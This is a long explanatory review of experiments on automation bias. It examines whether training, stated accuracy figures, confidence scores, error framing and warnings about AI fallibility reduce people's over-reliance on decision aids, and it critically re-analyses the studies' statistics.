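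The pilot study had no one-person crews for comparison, so by itself it can't show whether a second pilot reduces errors. Skitka also doesn't report its results by type of briefing. The study therefore shows that automation bias affects professionals too, but not whether instruction helps them. The evidence that instruction reduces commission errors comes from the students.

### People who were only told that the aid might fail

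A later experiment in Berlin shows more closely what a warning alone achieves. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students on the simulated life-support system described earlier. The training was far more thorough than Skitka's, with a four-hour session on finding and managing faults by hand, then further practice with the aid on another day.

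All the students were told that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid worked perfectly throughout practice, so this warning was their only preparation for its failures. The other half also encountered two faults during practice that the aid failed to announce.

In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then failed to announce the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned about such failures, 80% missed the fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced such failures in practice. Then 22% of the warning-only group missed the next unannounced fault, about the same as the others. One failure during the test seems to have taught them what the warning had not, although the groups were very small, with about ten people in the warning-only group.

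While the aid reported no problem, the told-only students still checked the system, but less often than they needed to. They opened about 14 readings a minute, compared with 19 in the other group. They knew how to find faults without the aid and, much like Skitka's verification crews, had a direct order to cross-check it.

Meeting unannounced faults in practice made students watch for them but did not improve their checking of diagnoses. The test's only wrong diagnosis came at the very end, and 74% of all the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. On the first nine faults, when the aid was right, students in both groups opened on average 60% of the readings they needed to confirm its diagnosis. Those who later caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89%, and those who followed it 49%.

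About a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had already opened every reading needed to disprove it, so an instruction to check the readings can't do much for them.

Like Skitka's experiments, this one had no unwarned group, but it shows how much error remained after a clear warning, careful training and an explicit order to cross-check.

### Can instruction prevent automation bias?

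In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on automation bias and on complacency, the habit of monitoring an automated system too little. They concluded that automation bias affects both novices and experts, can affect teams as well as individuals, and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions".

These experiments support the claim if "prevented" means eliminated. The most fully instructed crews still followed 43% of the wrong directives, and no briefing measurably reduced omission errors. Three-quarters of the Berlin students followed a wrong diagnosis after hours of training and a warning. The pilots were also susceptible, despite having far more experience.

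The bias briefing cut commission errors by about a third, so the verdict goes too far if it means that instruction makes no difference. Someone who reads it that way would leave out a briefing that takes a few minutes and may prevent one wrong action in three.

The verdict is also broad about what counts as training. Skitka's training about the bias was a spoken explanation before a practice flight. It included no planted failures to practise on and no feedback on how well a crew had checked. The Berlin students who met unannounced faults in practice were much better at catching the first fault in the test, which suggests that more practical training can reduce at least one type of error for a while. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that brief verbal instruction partly reduces commission errors and has no demonstrated effect on omission errors.

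Even that claim depends on one experiment with 32 crews per briefing. The interval around its main result runs from less than half an error to more than two errors, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about a tenth to about a half. Significant effects in small experiments also tend to be overestimates, because a smaller observed difference would not have been significant. Repeating the experiment with several hundred participants, including a group told about the bias but not ordered to check, would be more useful than further argument over these numbers.

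The timing also favored the briefing, because crews heard it just before flying a single session and nobody tested them again. Morewedge and colleagues found that a debiasing video still reduced other biases two months later, so a lasting effect is possible, but for a pilot or a doctor it would have to persist through years of the aid being right.

Planted errors were also frequent in these simulations. In the first experiment, about one directive in 16 was wrong. An aid in regular use might issue one wrong directive in several hundred, and the training would then have to keep working through long stretches in which checking found no errors. The Berlin results suggest another difficulty. If people learn quickly from the first failure they meet, part of a briefing's apparent effect may come from the many failures in the session, which briefed crews were more likely to notice because they were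 checking.

A smaller worry is that some crews given the bias briefing may have checked to please the experimenters, since the briefing had told them which errors were being studied. But the verification crews knew almost as well what the experimenters wanted, and their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. A wish to please would also have to have reduced only commission errors, since the bias briefing described both kinds of error and only commission errors fell.

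## Experiments that state how often the aid is right

Participants in the simulator experiments were told that the aid could fail but not how often, so they had to guess, and Skitka's students guessed far too high. An experimenter can instead state a true figure, but choosing which one is difficult because, as with the tumour scans, an aid can have a high overall accuracy while most of its alarms are wrong.

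### What a single accuracy figure leaves out

Suppose an alarm goes off for 95% of real problems (its hit rate, which doctors call sensitivity, in a different sense from d′) and stays silent in 95% of the cases where nothing is wrong (its specificity). If 2% of cases are real problems, then 20 out of 1,000 cases are real, and the alarm goes off for 19 of them. It also goes off for 49 of the 980 cases where nothing is wrong, so 19 of the 68 alarms, or about 28%, are right.

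In general, if s is the hit rate, t the specificity and b the base rate (the share of cases that are real problems), then

predictive value of an alarm = s × b / [s × b + (1 − t) × (1 − b)].

The base rate depends on where people use the alarm, so the same device can be nearly always right in one place and nearly always wrong in another.

| Cases that are real problems | Overall accuracy | Alarms that are right | Silences that are right |
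|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 10% | 95% | 68% | 99.4% |
| 2% | 95% | 28% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2% | over 99.99% |

"95% accurate" is true in every row. In the 2% row, a broken alarm that never went off would be 98% accurate.

Not knowing the aid's two predictive values costs the user money. As before, a check costs $3 and catches 80% of errors, and each error that gets through costs $100. A user who knows only that the aid is wrong 5% of the time should check all 1,000 cases, since each check prevents $4 of losses on average. The checks cost $3,000, and the ten errors that still get through cost another $1,000. A user who knows the two predictive values checks only the 68 alarms, for $204, and loses about $1,080 to errors. In total, the second user pays about a third as much for nearly the same protection. Checking the cases without alarms is also worthwhile if a missed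 problem costs far more than a false alarm, but on these numbers only once a miss costs about $3,500.

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) describes a survey by Kay and colleagues about aids for tasks such as monitoring electricity use. When judging whether an aid was good enough, respondents tended to give more weight to its hit rate than to the predictive value of its positive answers.

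An aid's accuracy can also be given by type of case, and might be 99% on typed forms and 70% on handwritten ones. Its confidence in a single answer is its estimate of the chance that the answer is right. Confidence is useful only if it is well calibrated, so that about 90 of every 100 answers given with 90% confidence are right.

Overall accuracy is the same for every piece of advice, so stating it can change c, the general willingness to accept advice. It can raise d′, the ability to tell good advice from bad, only if users combine it with a sense of which cases they know well. Predictive values, rates by type and confidence scores vary from one piece of advice to the next, so they can in principle raise d′.

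### Overall accuracy, stated in advance

Yin and her co-authors ran three experiments with nearly 3,800 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants read about a real person at a speed-dating event and predicted whether that person wanted to see their date again. They then saw a computer model's yes-or-no prediction and could change their answer.

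In the first experiment, 1,994 participants made 40 predictions each. Some got no information about the model's accuracy. Others read that it had been right for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the people in a large data set, and saw the figure again beside every prediction. All four figures were true, because the experimenters had built four models that reached those accuracies on 500 test cases. They then picked 40 events on which all four models made the same predictions, so every participant got identical advice, which was right 80% of the time.

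During the first 20 predictions, people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than the rest. Those who had read 60% or 70% behaved much like those given no figure. The effect was clear but modest, since the stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer. Offering half the participants ten cents for each correct answer, on top of a flat $1.50, made no detectable difference.

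He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, found that about 75% of people's final answers matched the model's when its accuracy was not stated, and about 80% did when it was stated as 90% or 95%. They consider even 80% too low for a model that accurate.

Agreement rates count right and wrong advice together, so the effect on accuracy can only be estimated roughly. If the extra agreement was spread evenly over all the advice, correct answers rose from 65 in 100 to 68, and the wrong predictions people accepted rose from 15 to 16. The high accuracy figures therefore probably made people slightly more accurate and slightly more prone to over-reliance.

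He and colleagues tested the same kind of statement with 281 people who approved or rejected loan applications. Participants decided each of ten cases alone, using facts such as income and credit history, then saw the aid's recommendation and decided again. One group saw only the recommendation. A second also saw that the aid was 75% accurate. A third saw that figure with a comparison, such as that the aid was about as accurate as a five-day weather forecast or about as reliable as French trains are at running on time.

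The plain figure had no detectable effect. People in the second group were no more likely to switch to right advice or resist wrong advice. Their final decisions were correct 55% of the time, against 54% in the group without a figure. With about 90 people in each group, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about 3 points worse to 5 points better, so a large benefit is unlikely.

He and colleagues had expected an effect because of the speed-dating experiments. But in those experiments, figures of 60% and 70% also had no effect, and 75% is much closer to those than to 90%, so the two studies are more consistent than the failed prediction suggests. People who get no figure may already behave as if the aid is right about 70% of the time, in which case a figure near that level gives them no new information.

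People who saw the comparisons got 48% of decisions right, 7 points below those who saw only the percentage. He and colleagues suspect that comparing the aid to a weather forecast or a late train reminds people of times when forecasts or timetables were wrong, which makes relying on the aid feel riskier than relying on themselves. One participant who thought forecasts were mostly wrong extended that distrust to the aid. Still, neither trust in the aid nor the reliance measures differed significantly between the groups, so the explanation is a guess. Fourteen of the 57 people who disliked the comparisons said the percentage was already clear enough. In a second study, 248 people saw several kinds of comparison, which also failed to produce appropriate reliance.

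*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) found a larger and stranger effect in an experiment on spotting deception. People trusted the aid's predictions more when they saw any accuracy figure than when they saw none. Trust was highest when the figure was 87%, but even a claimed accuracy of 50% raised it, although that is no better than chance when there are two possible answers. Perhaps any figure suggests that somebody has tested the aid, and people respond to that and overlook the figure itself.

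Restating the percentage as a count of cases, which the study calls a frequency explanation, removed the anomaly. A claim of 50% accuracy then had almost the same effect on trust as no claim. The count kept the claim from raising trust, but did little to lower trust below the level found when accuracy wasn't mentioned.

*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), another study of deception, found that guidelines and an accuracy statement did not significantly increase trust. People trusted the aid's correct predictions more than its incorrect ones, but this may only be because they could sometimes see the right answer themselves and so agreed with the aid when it was right.

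None of these experiments found that stating the aid's overall accuracy reduced acceptance compared with giving no figure, even when the stated accuracy was low. A high figure increased acceptance, and a low one sometimes did too. All of the figures gave the share of right answers. Stating the share of wrong answers may have a different effect, even though the information is the same.

A low stated accuracy also isn't always a reason to accept less of the aid's advice, since the aid may still be right more often than the user. In a pilot for the loan study, 20 people working without the aid got only 43% of decisions right, so for them an accurate figure of 75% for the aid was a reason to accept all its advice.

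### When people have seen the aid's record

People's trust in an aid depends on what they see when they use it as well as on its stated accuracy, and other experiments suggest that failures weigh heavily. Yin and colleagues cite work by Dietvorst and others in which people stopped trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it outperformed human forecasters. They also cite experiments by Yu and colleagues with a simulated factory inspection system, whose users were told nothing about its accuracy beforehand but judged it correctly from feedback and settled at a matching level of trust.

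Yin and colleagues tested the two kinds of information together. After the first 20 predictions, participants saw how many they and the model had each got right. Then they made 20 more. In the first two experiments, the model's displayed score was 80%, 100% or 55%. In the third, with 1,042 people, the experimenters varied both this score and the original accuracy claim.

| Accuracy claimed at the start | Model's score on the feedback screen | Did the claim still affect how often people followed the model? |
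|---|---|---|
| None, 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% | 80% | Yes, but much less than before |
| 60% or 90% | 100% | Yes |
| 60% or 90% | 55% | No detectable effect |
| 50% or 90% | 55%, 80% or 100% | Yes, at every score |

He and colleagues overstate the result of the first experiment when they say that the model's observed accuracy cancelled out the stated one. The share of variation in switching explained by the stated accuracy fell from about 6% to 1.4%, but the effect remained significant. The stated accuracy stopped having an effect only in the sub-experiment where the model had just scored 55%, and even there it had an effect when the gap between the stated accuracies was wider, at 50% against 90%.

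If a model gets 16 of 20 cases right, its true accuracy could easily be anywhere between about 60% and 90%. If it had scored 90% on the 500 test cases, adding the 20 new cases would lower the estimate only to 89.6%. So if the new cases are like the test cases, participants gave the feedback screen far too much weight. But Yin and colleagues point out that the data developers use to test a model can look very different from the cases it is used on. A user who gives extra weight to the new cases is allowing for that difference, perhaps without knowing it.

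A score of 55%, by contrast, gave participants who had read "90%" good reason to conclude that the claim did not hold for these cases. A model that is right 90% of the time would get 11 or fewer out of 20 right less than once in 10,000 tries. In the third experiment, the claim still influenced some participants in this position. A false or outdated accuracy figure can therefore keep influencing people, though less strongly, after they have seen strong evidence against it.

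The third experiment also shows how a short record can mislead. In its second half, everyone got the same advice, which was right 80% of the time. People who had seen the model score 100% followed that advice more often than people who had seen it score 55%.

Participants got no feedback on individual predictions, so they learned the model's "observed" accuracy from a screen rather than by watching it fail. The experiments therefore compare an accuracy figure from a separate test with one from the participant's own recent cases, and people gave more weight to the second. Bahner's students, by contrast, met the aid's failures directly and had to deal with them. A developer could copy the feedback screen wherever somebody eventually learns the right answers, as a bank does when a loan goes unpaid. This is harder where users seldom learn the right answers, as is the case for most chatbot users.

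### Knowing the aid's accuracy without knowing one's own

The feedback screen also showed people their own score, which may have mattered as much as the model's. Yin and colleagues looked at how individuals changed their behaviour after the screen. The data were consistent with people comparing themselves with the model and trusting it more if it had done better than they had. But when the model's score was far below the original claim, trust did not rise even among people the model had outperformed. This suggests that an inflated claim can make people rely on an aid less than its performance warrants.

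To use an accuracy figure given in advance, people have to compare it with their own accuracy, which they tend to overestimate. He and colleagues suggest that participants in their loan study overestimated their own skill at judging loans. Participants averaged 52% correct across all three groups. The aid was right in 7 of the 10 cases, so anyone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 70%. Difficulty understanding the figure didn't seem to be the reason, because participants who were comfortable with numbers used the aid no better than those who weren't.

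Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people checking facts responded too little to confident AI predictions, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgement and less because they underrated the AI. If that holds generally, telling people how accurate the aid is addresses only the smaller cause. A statement such as "The aid is right 80% of the time, and people doing this task alone are right 60% of the time" would address both, but it would also require measuring how accurate people are alone.

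In the loan study, participants' final decisions matched the aid's recommendation in about 70% of cases and were correct in 52%. Because there were two options and the aid was right 7 times out of 10, these figures imply that participants accepted about 65% of the right advice and 79% of the wrong advice. The paper's breakdown of mistakes is consistent with this, since 49% came from agreeing with the aid when it was wrong and 51% from disagreeing when it was right.

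Participants accepted wrong advice more often than right advice, probably because the cases the aid got wrong also misled people. The experimenters had deliberately included these cases, and the aid had been unsure about all of them. Many participants would probably have given the same wrong answers without the aid. In the pilot, people working alone got 68% of the easier cases right and only 20% of the hard ones. A figure of 75% for the whole set couldn't help participants, because they needed to know which loans were the hard ones.

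### Figures that differ from one answer to the next

The coarsest way to break down an aid's accuracy by its answer is to give one figure for alarms and another for silences. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, had 60 people do a simulated surveillance task with an automated aid and compared several kinds of figure, including the hit rate with the specificity, the two predictive values, and the overall chance that the aid was right. Some kinds helped more than others, and the researchers advise designers not to show hit rates and specificities directly.

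This fits the alarm example. A hit rate is the probability that the alarm goes off if there is a threat, but an operator who has just heard the alarm needs to know the probability that there is a threat. To work that out from the hit rate, the operator would have to know the base rate and apply the formula while doing another task. It is much easier for the designer to do the calculation once and display "about 3 in 10 of these alarms are real". The designer then has to update the figure whenever the base rate changes.

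The next step is to describe the kinds of cases the aid gets wrong. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) sets out three requirements for such descriptions. They should be actionable, so that people can decide whether to rely on the aid and how to override it when it is wrong. They should also be simple enough to remember and limited to significant patterns, meaning common failures or those with the worst consequences. For example, users of a loan program might be told, "It approves too many applicants who have no credit history," so that they know when to be suspicious and in which direction it errs.

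Telling users which type of case an aid often gets wrong can help where an overall accuracy figure can't. Suppose an aid is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and 10 of the cases belong to a type that it gets wrong 8 times out of 10. A user who knows only the 80% figure does best by accepting all the advice, and gets 80 cases right. A user who also knows about the bad type gives the opposite answer on those 10 cases, accepts the advice on the other 90, and gets 86 right. The second user accepts 12 pieces of wrong advice instead of 20 and rejects only 2 pieces of right advice, so d′, the signal detection measure of how well a user tells right advice from wrong, rises.

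Blanchard and colleagues report that descriptions of an aid's error patterns improved both error detection and appropriate reliance in three domains, whereas general warnings had weak and mixed results. The evidence is limited, as they acknowledge. Someone must first find the patterns by testing the aid on many cases with known answers. The descriptions leave out any pattern that nobody has found, and users who have a list of weak spots may check other cases less carefully. If an update changes the aid, an old description could direct users to the wrong cases.

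The most specific figure an aid can give is its confidence in the answer at hand. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people first worked with an AI's advice alone and then with one of several additions to it. When the addition was the AI's confidence level, people relied on the advice more than before when it was right and less when it was wrong. Telling users about errors is meant to produce this pattern, but few of the interventions covered here have done so. Another group, which got feedback intended to help people match their own confidence to the AI's accuracy, hardly changed. Both groups had the same amount of practice, so practice alone is less likely to explain the improvement in the group shown the AI's confidence.

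Earlier results were less consistent. He and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people switched to the AI's answer more often when its confidence was high than when it was low or not shown. They also describe an experiment by Green and colleagues, on loans and defendants awaiting trial, in which adding confidence scores did not make people more accurate. People in that experiment were also poor at judging their own accuracy, and a confidence score is useful only to someone who can compare it with something, such as their own chance of being right.

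Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time. It gives half its answers with 95% confidence and half with 65%, and both numbers are accurate. A user who is right 75% of the time on either half should accept the high-confidence answers and decide the rest alone. This gives 85% correct, compared with 80% for accepting everything. A user who is right only 60% of the time should accept everything, and the confidence scores help only by showing where a check would be worthwhile. If that user believes they are right 75% of the time, they will use the scores to override the aid on the uncertain half, and their accuracy will fall to 77.5%.

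The calculation also depends on accurate scores. If the aid shows 95% for answers that are right 65% of the time, a user who sensibly relies on the score will accept wrong answers more confidently than with no score. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues compared well-calibrated and badly calibrated scores, and note that few others have studied the difference. Many chatbots express uncertainty in words, with no number that anyone could check.

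Agarwal and colleagues reach a more radical conclusion. The best arrangement they found was to let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident and to pass the uncertain ones to people, along with its full prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing beyond dividing the cases this way. In the example above, this division gives the same 85% as a user who reads the scores correctly, without depending on the user to do so. But nobody looks at the confident half, so at 95% accuracy between two and three wrong answers in every 100 cases would get through, whatever users were told.

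## Experiments that stress the risk of error or urge scepticism

People often react differently to two wordings of the same fact, such as "right 80% of the time" and "wrong 20% of the time". Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, describe an experiment by Levin and colleagues in which people thought a medical treatment more effective when told it had a 50% success rate than when told it had a 50% failure rate. Psychologists call this attribute framing. If it carries over to decision aids, a designer could make users more careful just by stating an aid's error rate instead of its accuracy rate.

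### "80% correct" and "20% wrong"

Earlier tests of this idea disagreed. Lacson and colleagues (2005) had people look for a target letter among other letters, using an aid described as either 80% correct or 20% incorrect. According to Vicente and Matute, the wording affected how people used the aid. Kim and Song (2020), in *The effect of message framing and timing on the acceptance*, gave people an AI's suggestions for solving a problem and described its performance positively, negatively or not at all. People accepted the suggestions more when they got no description. A later experiment by the same pair used the Desert Survival Problem, in which people choose the items that would be most useful to someone stranded in a desert. The effects of "80% accuracy" and "20% error rate" did not differ in either experiment.

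In Kim and Song's study, any figure reduced acceptance, while in the deception experiment described earlier, any figure raised trust. Both results are possible if people compare the figure with what they had assumed. A figure of 80% would lower trust for someone who thought the AI was nearly always right and raise it for someone who thought the AI was guessing. People in the desert exercise also had nothing to check a suggestion against, so lower acceptance may mean that they turned down good suggestions along with bad ones.

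Vicente and Matute built a task in which participants could always work out the right answer by looking. Participants played clinicians testing tissue samples for an invented disease. Each sample was a picture of dark pink and light yellow cells, and the majority colour showed whether the patient had the disease. The hardest samples had a 60/40 split. In the pair's earlier work, people without an aid got between 0% and 6% of such samples wrong.

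A supposed AI labelled each of 60 samples positive or negative. It was right on 50 and wrong on the other 10, which were all of one kind, such as samples with 40% dark cells. None of these 10 appeared among the first ten samples, because Vicente and Matute didn't want participants to start with a bad impression of the AI. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI, to test whether those who had worked with it would keep making its mistake, which Vicente and Matute call acquiring the AI's bias. They had found this effect in an earlier study, and they cite a case report on clinicians whose own decisions shifted after long exposure to a model's predictions.

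They ran three experiments and registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance each time. In the first, 175 university students all read that the AI offered recommendations to help doctors. One group also read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, and another that 80% were correct. (The true figures were 16.7% and 83.3%.)

| What the students read | Students | Errors on samples the AI got wrong | Errors on the same kind of sample after the AI was off |
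|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of recommendations are wrong | 64 | 13% | 7% |
| 80% of recommendations are correct | 52 | 20% | 13% |
| No figure | 59 | 29% | 19% |

The data don't establish that stressing the risk of error works better than stressing accuracy, although Vicente and Matute conclude in their abstract that it does. The averages fall in the order they predicted, but the gap between the two wordings is 7 points, and a 95% interval calculated from the printed averages and standard deviations runs from 5 points in favour of stressing accuracy to 19 in favour of stressing the risk of error. An experiment would need about 300 people per wording to detect a 7-point gap reliably.

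The only reliable difference was between "20% wrong" and no figure, and it appeared only in the second half of the AI's ten mistakes. Students with no figure followed the AI more as the task went on, whereas students who had read "20% wrong" stayed about as cautious as at the start. The figure may therefore have kept students from forming a habit of following the AI. It did no measurable harm, since students in every group rejected only 1% or 2% of the AI's correct labels. A glance at the sample was usually enough to confirm a correct label.

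The students also estimated afterwards how often the AI had been wrong. Those given no figure came closest to the true rate, at 22%, but they had followed its mistakes the most. Skitka's students also knew that their aid was fallible and followed it anyway. The "80% correct" group gave the highest estimate, 35%, with a very wide spread of answers. A few of them may have typed in the share of correct answers by mistake. Eight people out of 52 answering "80" would be enough to produce both the high average and the wide spread.

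Even if "20% wrong" does make people more careful, the organisation that writes the message may prefer to state how often the system is right. A University at Buffalo news release (2025) about a study of how employees respond to AI errors quotes Laura Amo, a professor there, as saying that stressing an AI's reliability and accuracy can encourage people to adopt it. An employer that has just paid for a system will usually want its staff to use it.

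### A general warning, tested twice

In the second experiment, Vicente and Matute replaced the percentage with a general warning. They recruited 198 people online, and all of them read that recommendations from diagnostic AI can help to reduce human error. Half then read that AI is not infallible, can be biased and can make wrong recommendations. The experiment therefore compared praise for AI alone with praise followed by a warning.

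For some participants the AI's ten mistakes were false positives (it called healthy samples diseased), and for the rest they were false negatives. The warning seemed to matter more for false positives, where errors fell from 35% to 15%, than for false negatives, where they fell from 24% to 19%. Vicente and Matute had expected this pattern, because calling a healthy patient ill looks like the safer mistake and people may go along with it unless something makes them think. But the difference between the two effects was not significant (p = 0.11), so it is safer to average them. On average, errors fell from about 30% without the warning to 17% with it, a reliable difference.

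The third experiment repeated the second with 243 new people and added a group who read the warning but never saw any AI labels.

| Third experiment | People | Errors on samples the AI got wrong | Errors on the same kind of sample after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, with AI | 81 | 32% | 15% |
| No warning, with AI | 84 | 35% | 24% |
| Warning, without AI | 78 | 4% | 6% |

This time the warning had almost no effect while the AI was on. Both groups with the AI made about eight times as many errors on these samples as people who worked alone, although more than 80% of each group said afterwards that they had noticed the AI making mistakes.

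Over all 60 samples, the group without AI got about 97% right, and the groups with it got about 94% right, whether or not they were warned. The AI slightly improved accuracy on one kind of sample, which it labelled correctly and people working alone sometimes got wrong, but it reduced accuracy more on the kind it mislabelled. People who are right 97% of the time lose accuracy overall if they defer to an aid that is right 83% of the time, as expected from the arithmetic on accepting advice. Vicente and Matute fairly reply that organisations often bring in aids to save time or staff, not to improve accuracy.

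### What happened after the AI was switched off

Vicente and Matute claim in their title that a warning reduces how far people acquire an AI's bias. For the third experiment, they base this on the final phase, in which the unwarned group made reliably more errors than people who had never seen the AI, while the warned group did not differ reliably from those people. They take this as evidence that the warning protected people.

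Failing to find a difference between two groups doesn't show that they are alike. Warned participants had a 15% error rate, halfway between the 6% of people without AI and the 24% of unwarned participants. If a 9-point gap is too small to show that the warned group did worse than the people without AI, it is also too small to show that the warned group did better than the unwarned group, and the paper reports no significant difference between warned and unwarned participants. That second comparison is the one that bears on the title. Taken by itself, a simple 95% interval for the difference runs from about zero to 18 points.

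This criticism applies only to the third experiment. The second and third used the same warning and almost the same procedure, so it is reasonable to pool them, assuming the warning has one true effect in this task.

| Second and third experiments pooled | Fewer errors with the warning | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| While the AI was on | 9 points | 1 to 16 |
| After the AI was off | 12 points | 5 to 18 |

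These figures again come from the printed averages and standard deviations. On this reading, the title's claim is probably right for the task that Vicente and Matute studied, although the effect is modest and their last experiment doesn't establish it. While the AI was on, unwarned people made about three errors on the ten samples that the AI got wrong, and the best estimate is that the warning prevented about one of them.

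The final phase included five samples with an exact 50/50 split, which had no right answer. People who had used the AI tended to label these in the direction of its mistake. The warning did not overcome this tendency in any of the three experiments, and in the first two neither a figure nor a warning reliably reduced it.

### Urging people to question every answer

In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested whether a stronger caution helps more than a mild one. They ran four small experiments with 131 people in total, two in a laboratory and two online. In two of the experiments, participants sorted geometric shapes into types A and B by rules they had to work out from examples. In the other two, they judged whether pictures of faces and everyday objects were photographs or AI-generated.

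Participants classified 216 items alone, then classified them again at least a day later with advice from a supposed AI. The AI was right about 90% of the time for the first three blocks of items. Its accuracy fell to 75%, 60% and 45% over the next three blocks, then returned to 90% for the last three. The three best performers won €40 each.

All participants heard that the AI did very well at the task but might still make some errors. Those given the sceptical version also heard that the errors could be very obvious to humans, and that human intuition was a useful guide even to errors that were not obvious. They were told to use the advice but to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it. As in Skitka's comparison of briefings, even the control group had a general warning, so the experiment measured the effect of adding scepticism to that warning.

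Peters and Scharlau analysed the results with signal detection theory. Their d′ measures how well a person told the two categories apart (type A from type B, or real from fake), whereas the d′ defined earlier measures how well a person told right advice from wrong. They calculated it for each person with and without the AI and took the difference as the gain or loss from the advice. On average, people gained 0.89 with the neutral instructions and 0.85 with the sceptical ones. The sceptical group gained reliably less when the advice was right. It also lost slightly less when the advice was wrong, but that difference could easily be chance.

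The paper's counts of accepted advice make the size of this easier to see.

| | Neutral instructions | Sceptical instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 85.9% | 85.1% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 46.0% | 44.2% |
| All decisions correct | 79.4% | 79.2% |

d′, as defined earlier, was nearly the same with neutral instructions (1.17) and sceptical ones (1.19), and general willingness to accept advice hardly changed. The sceptical instructions cut acceptance of wrong advice by 1.8 points and of right advice by 0.7, a ratio of about 2.5 to 1, which is short of the 4 to 1 needed with an aid that is right 80% of the time.

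TRR 318, the research programme to which the study belongs, says in a summary that calling for scepticism tends to make performance worse. A loss of 0.2 points is too small to support that. Of the four experiments, one favoured the sceptical instructions (shapes, in the laboratory), the same task online leaned against them, and the two with pictures showed little difference. Peters and Scharlau report Bayes factors of 0.07 and 0.03 for the effect of the instructions on accepting advice and on switching to it, which means the data were about 14 and 33 times as likely if the instructions made no difference. These calculations treat more than 28,000 decisions from 131 people as independent, so the evidence is weaker than those ratios suggest. Still, the instructions appear to have had almost no effect.

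People's reported trust fell and their distrust rose once the AI's accuracy had dropped to 60% and then 45%, but not after the first drop to 75%. (The abstract states the opposite, but the discussion and the TRR 318 summary both report that trust fell.) Trust stayed low after the AI recovered, but performance returned to its earlier level. Attitude and reliance therefore differed again, since people who said they trusted the AI less were using it about as well as before.

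### More checking without clearly better decisions

Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) gave people an AI-based dashboard for choosing among job applicants. Participants told about the system's possible errors verified more intensively and rated the quality of their own decisions higher. Telling participants that they were responsible for the decision had neither effect, which surprised the researchers.

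In the steps from doubt to reliance, the information about errors got people as far as attempted verification. Their higher opinion of their own decisions is not evidence that they chose better applicants. Vicente and Matute cite this experiment among those in which telling people about errors did not necessarily stop them from following wrong recommendations. Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024), in *The application of AI in digital HRM*, a study by an overlapping team, found that explaining the AI's possible shortcomings did not change the relationship between how widely people searched and how good their selections were. So a warning may lead people to look at more, but it doesn't seem to make their search more productive.

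Vered and colleagues (2023), as described by Vicente and Matute, found a more discouraging result. They told participants about the AI's limitations and possible sources of error, and made clear that its advice was not always correct and that participants could change or contradict it. Participants followed its wrong recommendations anyway, though those who began with a bad impression of the AI were more reluctant to accept its advice. This agrees with the Berlin life-support experiment, where students learned more from experiencing failures than from hearing about them. It also means that Vicente and Matute, who hid the AI's mistakes during the first ten samples, tested their warning under harder conditions than it would face with an aid that fails early on.

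Vicente and Matute note that attempts to make people think badly of an AI, including one with radiologists, have had inconsistent results. They also cite Gaba and colleagues (2024), who found that an explicit warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

### Why a warning might help in one task and not in another

Vicente and Matute might have found some benefit, and Peters and Scharlau none, because their experiments differed in how visible the errors were, how easy the task was, how noticeable the warning was, and how recently people had read it.

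Time since the warning explains little here. Vicente and Matute showed their warning once, before a task of about 15 minutes. In their first experiment, the gap between informed and uninformed students grew during the task, and in the second it showed no sign of shrinking. Peters and Scharlau's instructions made no difference even in the first third of the session. A warning may well wear off over weeks of use, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test this.

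The prominence of the message doesn't explain the split either. Vicente and Matute put their warning on a separate screen. Peters and Scharlau had their online participants summarise the instructions, so they probably didn't miss them, but the sceptical version still didn't help online. Showing a caution throughout the task, as Peters and Scharlau suggest trying, might still work better than giving it once.

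The visibility of errors is a better candidate explanation. Anyone who looked carefully at a tissue sample could see that a label was wrong, and the AI was always wrong about the same kind of sample, so a person who caught one error could learn what to look for. In the Paderborn tasks the errors were random, and a face generated by a good image model may look no different from a photograph, so a participant who questioned every label would often have had no way to tell whether it was right. *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction*, a follow-up by Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2026), fits this explanation. Participants distributed their visual attention according to how hard an item was to classify, not whether the AI had classified it correctly, and the change in attention observed in the experiment did not help them judge the classifications afterwards.

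Ease also matters because it determines how much scepticism can help. The counts in the two papers can be compared directly, and those for the tissue samples come from the third experiment.

| Share of answers that are right | Tissue samples | Shapes and pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 97% | 66% |
| The AI alone | 83% | 80% |
| People with the AI, no extra warning | 94% | 79% |
| People with the AI, after the warning or sceptical instructions | 94% | 79% |

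With the tissue samples, people would have gained three points by ignoring the AI, so even a crude warning that put them off using it would have helped. Ignoring the AI would have lost them about 13 points with the shapes and pictures. People had already done almost exactly as well on those as they would have by accepting every answer, and their intuition was right two times in three, so a hint to trust it was poor advice. The sceptical instructions could have helped only by making people better at spotting which answers were wrong, and telling people to be sceptical doesn't teach them how to do that.

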